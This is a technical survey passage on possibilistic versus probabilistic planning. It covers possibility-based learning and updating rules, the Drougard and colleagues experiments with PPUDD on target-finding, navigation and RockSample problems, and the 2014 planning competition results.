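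Learning possibilistic values directly would be awkward because Q-learning relies on averaging. If an agent instead kept the minimum of everything it had experienced, one fall in a thousand crossings would permanently set the ledge's value to the lowest level. To avoid this, the agent needs to assign a level to how surprising the fall was, which requires a rule for turning counts into levels. The conversion formulas supply one, but they give a fall the same possibility after 1 fall in 20 crossings as after 50 in 1,000.

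Baaj and Marquis's Π-NeSy learns a possibilistic system from examples without averaging. A neural network recognises digits in images, and its probabilities are converted into possibilities. If-then rules then combine these by min and max to reach conclusions, such as whether two images show the same digit. Each rule has two parameters that limit how certain its conclusions can be. Baaj and Marquis find these parameters by solving a system of min-max equations for each set of examples, because gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, does not apply directly to min and max. If noisy data make the equations contradictory, they solve the nearest system that has a solution. The method performed well on puzzles built from images of digits, including Sudoku, but these are classification tasks in which no action changes the state.

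In a 2026 paper, Baaj and Marquis train a probabilistic classifier on examples whose labels are possibility distributions. For each label, they accept every probability distribution that satisfies its bounds and ranking, and correct the classifier only as far as the nearest acceptable one, so a prediction already in the set is not penalized. This avoids the arbitrary step in converting each label into a single probability distribution. In their experiments it could improve predictions, including on a language task whose human annotators disagreed.

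### Possibility as a number

Much recent work on possibility theory uses a numerical version, whereas possibilistic planning uses an ordinal one. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the theory has several forms and adopts one that closely resembles probability. As in the ordinal theory, ignorance means that every case has possibility 1, and an event is as possible as its most possible case, but the degrees are real numbers that the agent multiplies and divides. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) summarises the relation to probability as optimisation taking the place of integration.

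Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, update a possibility function $f$ over a parameter $\theta$ after data $y$ by the rule

$$f(\theta\mid y)=\frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,y)}\,f(\theta)}{\sup_{\theta'}e^{-\ell(\theta',y)}\,f(\theta')},$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $\theta$ fits the data. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, $e^{-\ell}$ is that probability, and the rule is Bayes' rule with a maximum in the denominator instead of a sum.

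In the ledge example, the rule separates the two sets of records that the conversion formula did not distinguish. The road is the better route if the chance of a fall on the ledge is above 9%. If the agent starts from total ignorance and records 1 fall in 20 crossings, the possibility that this chance is 9% or more is 0.79, so the data have hardly excluded it. After 50 falls in 1,000 crossings, the possibility is about 0.00001. The agent needs no prior probabilities to calculate these figures.

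Weak evidence also accumulates under the numerical rule. In the earlier example of one good photograph of a solid ledge followed by blurred ones that show a crack, "cracked" has a possibility of 0.25 after the first photograph. Each of the first three blurred photographs raises this by half, and the fourth raises it to 1 and lowers "solid" to 0.79. Under Bayes' rule, "cracked" also becomes more likely than "solid" after the fourth blurred photograph.

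Ni and colleagues use this calculus to make neural networks less overconfident. A full Bayesian treatment would average over every setting of a network's millions of parameters, which is impractical. Ni and colleagues instead rate a prediction as highly as the most plausible setting that produces it, and train the network to approximate the result with a simple formula. The change takes about ten lines of training code, and the method matched or beat comparable ones on a range of benchmarks.

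These successes support the claim, shared by the possibilistic planners, that possibility is a good way to represent ignorance. But they do not support planning on a five-level scale, because the numerical rule requires a probability for each observation, which an engineer with only photographs of the ledge cannot supply.

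## Experiments comparing possibilistic and probabilistic planners

An engineer who can rank outcomes but has no figures for them can guess the figures and use an ordinary probabilistic planner. Experiments can partly settle whether a robot does better with the ranking or the guesses, but few people have run them. Sabbadin compared algorithms for possibilistic and probabilistic MDPs in a conference paper in 2000. Drougard and colleagues cite that paper for the point that a possibilistic model necessarily approximates a probabilistic one. They add that the two theories behave alike when one outcome is far more probable than the others. Most of the evidence comes from their experiments in 2013 and 2014 and from a planning competition in 2014.

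### Finding the right target

In the 2013 simulation by Drougard and colleagues, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid. Two targets, A and B, stand in the neighbouring corners, each nine steps away, and the robot has to identify A and reach it as soon as possible. Its moves always succeed, and it always knows its own position. At every step it photographs both targets, and image-processing software labels each one A or B, sometimes wrongly.

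The probabilistic planner assumed that a label is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-d/10}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target in squares. This gives 70% from the starting corner, 84% from four squares away and 100% on the target itself. Each step costs 1, ending at A earns 100 and ending at B loses 100. Drougard and colleagues computed the policy with APPL, an approximate planner for POMDPs with a partly visible state. They set the discount factor to 0.99 and the precision to 0.046, the finest that fitted in memory.

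In the possibilistic model, a correct label has possibility level 1 everywhere. The level of a wrong label is proportional to the distance from the target, rising from 0 on the target to 1 in the opposite corner, so the scale has about fifty levels. Standing on A has preference level 1 and everything else has level 0. The planner used the optimistic criterion over observations.

The simulated world differed from what the probabilistic planner assumed. Whenever the robot was more than four squares from both targets, each label was wrong with a probability $P_{bad}$ above one half. Otherwise, the planner's formula was correct. Drougard and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and scored each run as 100 minus the number of steps the robot needed to identify and reach A.

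The misleading labels lowered the possibilistic robot's average reward less than the probabilistic robot's. Drougard and colleagues then fixed $P_{bad}$ at 0.8 and gave both robots a starting belief that favoured the wrong target, and the possibilistic robot again earned more. The French journal version, by Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2015), *Processus décisionnels de Markov possibilistes à observabilité mixte*, adds that the probabilistic policy does better when $P_{bad}$ is 0.6 or less.

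### Why the probabilistic robot went round in circles

Suppose A is the northern target and $P_{bad}$ is 0.8. The first pair of labels is then wrong about both targets 64% of the time. The probabilistic robot assumes each label has a 70% chance of being right, so after two wrong labels it puts the odds that A is the eastern target at 5.6 to 1 and heads east. More wrong labels on the way strengthen this belief.

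The labels become reliable four squares from the eastern target. Three correct readings of that target, from four, three and two squares away, multiply the odds in favour of the northern target by about 340, and the robot turns round. But to reach the northern target it has to cross the area where the labels are misleading, and there its belief reverses again. Two more steps east would have removed the confusion permanently, because the model treats a label read on the target as certain. For the same reason, the average reward rises again when $P_{bad}$ is very high, as the robot is then confident enough in the wrong target to walk all the way there and discover the error.

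The possibilistic robot avoids the loop because its belief does not change when a new observation is less reliable than the ones behind that belief. From the starting corner, a wrong pair of labels has a possibility level of 0.71, so the northern target falls only to that level. Four squares from the eastern target, a wrong label has level 0.31, so one correct reading reverses the belief. On the way back across the grid, the misleading labels have levels above 0.31 and do not change the belief.

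The possibilistic robot reverses its beliefs so readily that a single bad photograph can turn it away from the right target, and at four squares a label is still wrong about one time in six. A Bayesian robot with several earlier readings in favour of that target would often carry on towards it. This is probably partly why the probabilistic policy does better when the distant labels are only slightly misleading.

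The journal version also gives a condition under which a possibilistic belief never becomes vaguer, as measured by the sum of its levels. The result applies to an agent that starts from total ignorance about a state that does not change. The condition is that observation levels below 1 in one state never equal those in another, which prevents two equally reliable but contradictory observations from cancelling each other. The target task does not meet this condition because a wrong pair of labels has the same level whichever target is A. Contradictory pairs observed from equally good positions would therefore return the robot to ignorance.

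### What the target test measures

The difference came from an error in the probabilistic planner's model. The planner solved that model almost exactly, and with 10,000 runs chance is an unlikely explanation. At $P_{bad}=0.8$, the model assumed that distant labels were right about 70% of the time, when they were wrong 80% of the time. With the true figure, the planner would have reversed every distant label and had a better sensor than the one it assumed. Even a planner that treated distant labels as random would have escaped the loop, because no observation made in the middle of the grid could have changed its belief.

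The scores can be compared with those of a simple policy in which the robot ignores its camera until it reaches a target. It tosses a coin to choose a target, walks there, and goes on to the other one if the first turns out to be B. Visiting B takes time but carries no other penalty. The robot would need 9 or 27 steps and earn 91 or 73, which is 82 on average. The averages that Drougard and colleagues plot for different values of $P_{bad}$ lie between 60 and 85. With a wrong starting belief they lie between 62 and 76, while a robot that trusted that belief and ignored its camera until it reached a target would have earned 73. At some error rates, then, the lower-scoring robot would have done better by ignoring its camera until it arrived.

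The possibilistic robot's advantage came from its update rule, which relied on closer photographs being more reliable. That ranking remained true in the simulated world, whereas the probabilities did not. It is doubtful that the robot won because it needed less information, since a formula based on exact distances supplied its possibility levels, and Drougard and colleagues remark that converting the probabilities into possibilities would have produced an equivalent model. The update rule is a real advantage if engineers usually get the order right and the numbers wrong, which is plausible for image-processing software. The experiment assumes this pattern of error, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

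When error rates are uncertain, the obvious comparison is with a planner that allows for a range of them. Drougard and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they planned to compare their approach with POMDPs that do this, which they described as extremely difficult to solve in practice. In the 2015 version, they repeated the point about difficulty and reported no such comparison.

### Decision diagrams with few leaves

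Their 2014 study instead examined whether a planner that knows the probabilities can gain by replacing them with possibility levels and solving the simpler problem exactly, despite the loss of detail.

Decision diagrams avoid listing a separate value for every state, which is wasteful when many states have the same value. A task described by twenty yes-or-no variables, for example, has about a million states. A decision diagram branches on one variable at a time, merges branches that would continue identically, and ends in leaves that hold the values. SPUDD, which Jesse Hoey and colleagues published in 1999, uses decision diagrams to solve ordinary MDPs, updating many states at once.

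Sums and products limit how many branches a diagram can merge. Suppose a machine can have ten faults, which cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. If the value of a state is the total cost of its faults, all 1,024 combinations have different values, so the diagram is a complete tree with 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. If the value is the cost of the worst fault, the diagram can test the faults from most to least expensive and stop at the first one present, which takes 10 tests and 11 leaves.

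Drougard and colleagues' algorithm, PPUDD (Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams), brings this advantage to planning. It computes only minimums and maximums, so every value stays on the scale $L$ and a diagram has at most one leaf per level of the scale. SPUDD's diagrams can have as many leaves as there are states.

PPUDD also avoids building a table of all transitions. For twenty variables such a table would have about $10^{12}$ entries per action. If each variable's next value depends on only three current ones, twenty small tables of 16 entries each are enough. Write $X'_i$ for the next value of variable $i$, and $\pi(X'_i\mid\cdot,a)$ for its possibility given the variables it depends on and the action $a$. The planner starts from the current value function, $q_0=V(X'_1,\dots,X'_n)$, and removes one variable at a time:

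$$q_i=\max_{X'_i}\ \min\big(\pi(X'_i\mid\cdot,a),\ q_{i-1}\big).$$

The last result, $q_n$, is the optimistic value of the action. The method is valid because a maximum over one variable can move past any term that does not contain that variable.

For example, suppose a rover succeeds only if its battery is charged and it is at the site. After driving, a charged battery has possibility level $\tfrac12$ and being at the site has possibility level $\tfrac34$. Removing the battery variable leaves a value of $\tfrac12$ if the rover is at the site and 0 otherwise. Removing the site variable then gives $\min(\tfrac34,\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$. SPUDD follows the same steps in the same order, but with sums and products.

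A decision diagram with few leaves can still be large. Even a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 can need exponentially many nodes, so the size has to be measured on actual problems.

### A robot that may disappear

The first set of problems came from the navigation domain of the 2011 international planning competition. A robot must cross a grid to reach a goal. Each action gives a reward of −1 until the robot arrives, and on some moves it vanishes with a known probability. Drougard and colleagues wrote two possibilistic versions. For each risky move, both versions keep the probability of either vanishing or surviving as a possibility level and raise the other to 1, because at least one outcome must be entirely possible.

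| Version | Level of the more probable outcome | Level of vanishing | Level of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | Its probability, if below one half | 1, if vanishing is the less probable outcome |
| M2 | Not fixed | 1 | Its probability |

SPUDD ran out of memory on the last three of the eight problems. PPUDD solved all eight, was many orders of magnitude faster with both versions, and used smaller diagrams. Drougard and colleagues then ran the policies in the original probabilistic model, where the dangers had their true frequencies. With M2, the robot reached the goal about as often as with SPUDD's policy on the problems that SPUDD could solve. With M1, it reached the goal less often, but in fewer steps when it succeeded. The step count makes M1 look better than it was because it leaves out the runs in which the robot vanished.

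The optimistic criterion explains the difference between the versions. Under M1, every move that the robot is more likely to survive than not has level 1. A route of four moves, each with a 60% chance of survival, therefore gets the highest possible value, although the robot would complete it only 13% of the time. All such routes tie, and the planner takes the shortest. Under M2, a route's value is the survival probability of its most dangerous move, so the planner looks for the route where that probability is highest.

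Like other possibilistic planners, M2 does not add up dangers. It still did about as well as SPUDD, so the competition's grids probably contain few choices where this matters.

The optimistic criterion is an odd choice here, because Drougard and colleagues themselves recommend it for tasks in which the agent cannot get stuck in a bad state, and a robot that has vanished cannot recover. The planner's caution had to come from the translation of probabilities into possibilities. A pessimistic planner with M1 would rank routes exactly as the optimistic one does with M2, provided that no move has more than a 50% chance of making the robot vanish. For example, under M1, vanishing on a move with a 10% risk has level 0.1, so the route's pessimistic value is at most 0.9, which is the survival probability that M2 records. The M2 results are therefore the closest these studies come to testing the pessimistic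 criterion.

Drougard and colleagues also tried APRICODD, an approximate version of SPUDD. They report that its settings were hard to tune, that it either took a huge amount of time to compute or produced worthless policies, and that PPUDD was faster and produced better policies whatever the settings.

### Sampling rocks without adding up rewards

RockSample is a standard test problem for POMDP planners in which a rover must find out which rocks are worth sampling. Its sensor is more reliable at close range. The rover gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one, and 10 for reaching the exit.

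The translation had to simplify both the sensor and the rewards. Beyond a chosen distance, checking a rock gives the possibilistic rover no information. Within that distance, a wrong reading has the lowest possibility level above 0, and it is impossible when the rover is on the rock. The rewards were harder to translate, because a possibilistic planner cannot add up the points for several rocks. Drougard and colleagues added a visible variable that counts the rocks the rover has checked. A final state has a positive preference level only if the rover is at the exit and no good rock remains. That level falls as the count rises and, with eight rocks, goes from 0.9 for a count of one to 0.2 for a count of eight.

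This objective differs from the original one. Under the real rewards, a rover that samples three of four good rocks and leaves earns 40 points, while one that samples all four earns 50, but the possibilistic model gives the first rover's final state level 0. The counter also works only because every rock is worth the same. If the rocks had many different values, the designer would have to store the running total in the state, which would enlarge the state space.

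PPUDD nevertheless did well when Drougard and colleagues compared it with APPL and with symbolic HSVI, a POMDP planner that also uses decision diagrams. APPL and symbolic HSVI keep improving an approximate policy for as long as they run, so the team stopped them at a precision of 1, a tenth of the reward for one good rock. Symbolic HSVI ran out of memory on the seventh problem and APPL on the eighth, while PPUDD continued past both and was many orders of magnitude faster. In a separate test, which gave APPL only as much computing time as PPUDD had used, PPUDD's policies earned a higher expected total reward under the original probabilistic model.

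Drougard and colleagues conclude that solving an approximate model exactly can work better than solving an exact model approximately. The experiment supports this for small time budgets, which is useful for a robot with a slow computer. It does not show how much time APPL would have needed to catch up on the problems that fit in its memory. Both competing planners compute a policy for many beliefs in advance. An online planner such as POMCP, which simulates futures from the current belief only, would have been a harder comparison. David Silver and Joel Veness published POMCP in 2010 and ran it on a RockSample problem with 15 rocks and more than seven million states.

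### The 2014 planning competition

PPUDD competed against planners of that kind in the fully observable track of the 2014 international probabilistic planning competition. *IPPC Discrete Track Results* (Sanner, Grzes and Hoey, 2014) describes the rules. The competition had eight domains with ten problems each, and each planner had 18 minutes per problem to plan and complete 30 runs of 40 steps. A planner's result was its undiscounted total reward. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the better of the results from acting at random and doing nothing, and 1 was the best competitor's result.

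| Planner | Average score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| PROST 2014 | 0.825 | 0.067 |
| PROST 2011 | 0.769 | 0.072 |
| G-Pack | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| PPUDD, version 1 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| PPUDD, version 2 | 0.310 | 0.076 |
| LRTDP | 0.198 | 0.061 |

PROST, the winner, simulates many futures from the current state and spends most of its simulations on the actions that have given high rewards so far. The 2011 version was available when Drougard and colleagues chose SPUDD and APRICODD as their opponents on the navigation problems. That version scored about twice as much as PPUDD.

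Several features of the competition put a possibilistic planner at a disadvantage. Its domains included traffic lights and lifts, where cars and passengers arrive at random and the reward accumulates at every step, so the task has no single goal to reach. PPUDD also had to translate probabilities and rewards automatically, without a designer to invent something like the rock counter. A crude translation can produce poor policies when the rewards are complex. Some problems were so large that their diagrams did not fit into memory even before planning began.

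Scott Sanner explains in *IPPC 2014 Final Results Analysis (and 2011 Comparison)* that he forgot to exclude illegal moves from the triangle tireworld problems, which made their descriptions massive and filled them with useless actions. This cannot explain PPUDD's position, because even if PPUDD scored nothing in that domain, its average over the other seven would be only 0.43, while G-Pack's was at least 0.70.

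The competition results are therefore less favourable to PPUDD than those of the 2014 study. Both gave the planners correct probabilities, but the competition added strong opponents and problems that PPUDD's designers had not adapted by hand. PPUDD did beat LRTDP, a probabilistic planner that also uses decision diagrams, which suggests that the possibilistic simplification helps most against methods that have the same problem with growing diagrams.

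The competition also had a track with hidden states, where the case for possibilistic beliefs ought to be strongest, but no possibilistic planner entered it. The two teams that entered, from Singapore and South Korea, both used POMCP in their systems. The Singapore team won with a score of 0.776. The South Korean team, which combined POMCP with symbolic HSVI, one of the probabilistic planners in the RockSample test, scored 0.329.

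### Comparisons since 2015

In 2015, Nicolas Drougard and colleagues presented a hybrid planner that can add up rewards, which removes one of PPUDD's limitations. They left testing it on the competition's POMDPs to future work.

No later experiments appear to have compared possibilistic planners with probabilistic ones, including current online planners and planners for robust POMDPs. Probabilistic planning has since advanced. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) reports that Prost-DD won the discrete MDP track of the next competition, in 2018. Prost-DD combines PROST with decision diagrams, so a planner can now get some of the benefit of compact diagrams while still using probabilities.

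The missing comparison with robust planners matters most for the target task. Suppose a robust planner were given only that the error rate for distant labels is between 30% and 80%. Because a label carries no information at 50%, the planner could not rely on distant photographs. This would favor keeping to one target until the robot was close enough to see clearly, much as the possibilistic robot does. The robust planner needs an interval for the error rate, while the possibilistic planner needs a ranking by distance, and an engineer might find either easy to supply.

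The other large gap is that the experiments did not test caution. The 2013 and 2014 studies all used the optimistic criterion over trajectories, and they scored policies by average reward or by how often the robot reached its goal. Neither score penalizes a rare disaster more than an average does, so a planner that gave up some reward to avoid one would have received no credit for its caution. A test on problems like the ledge would also have to report the worst runs and include the CVaR planners, which are designed to improve those runs.
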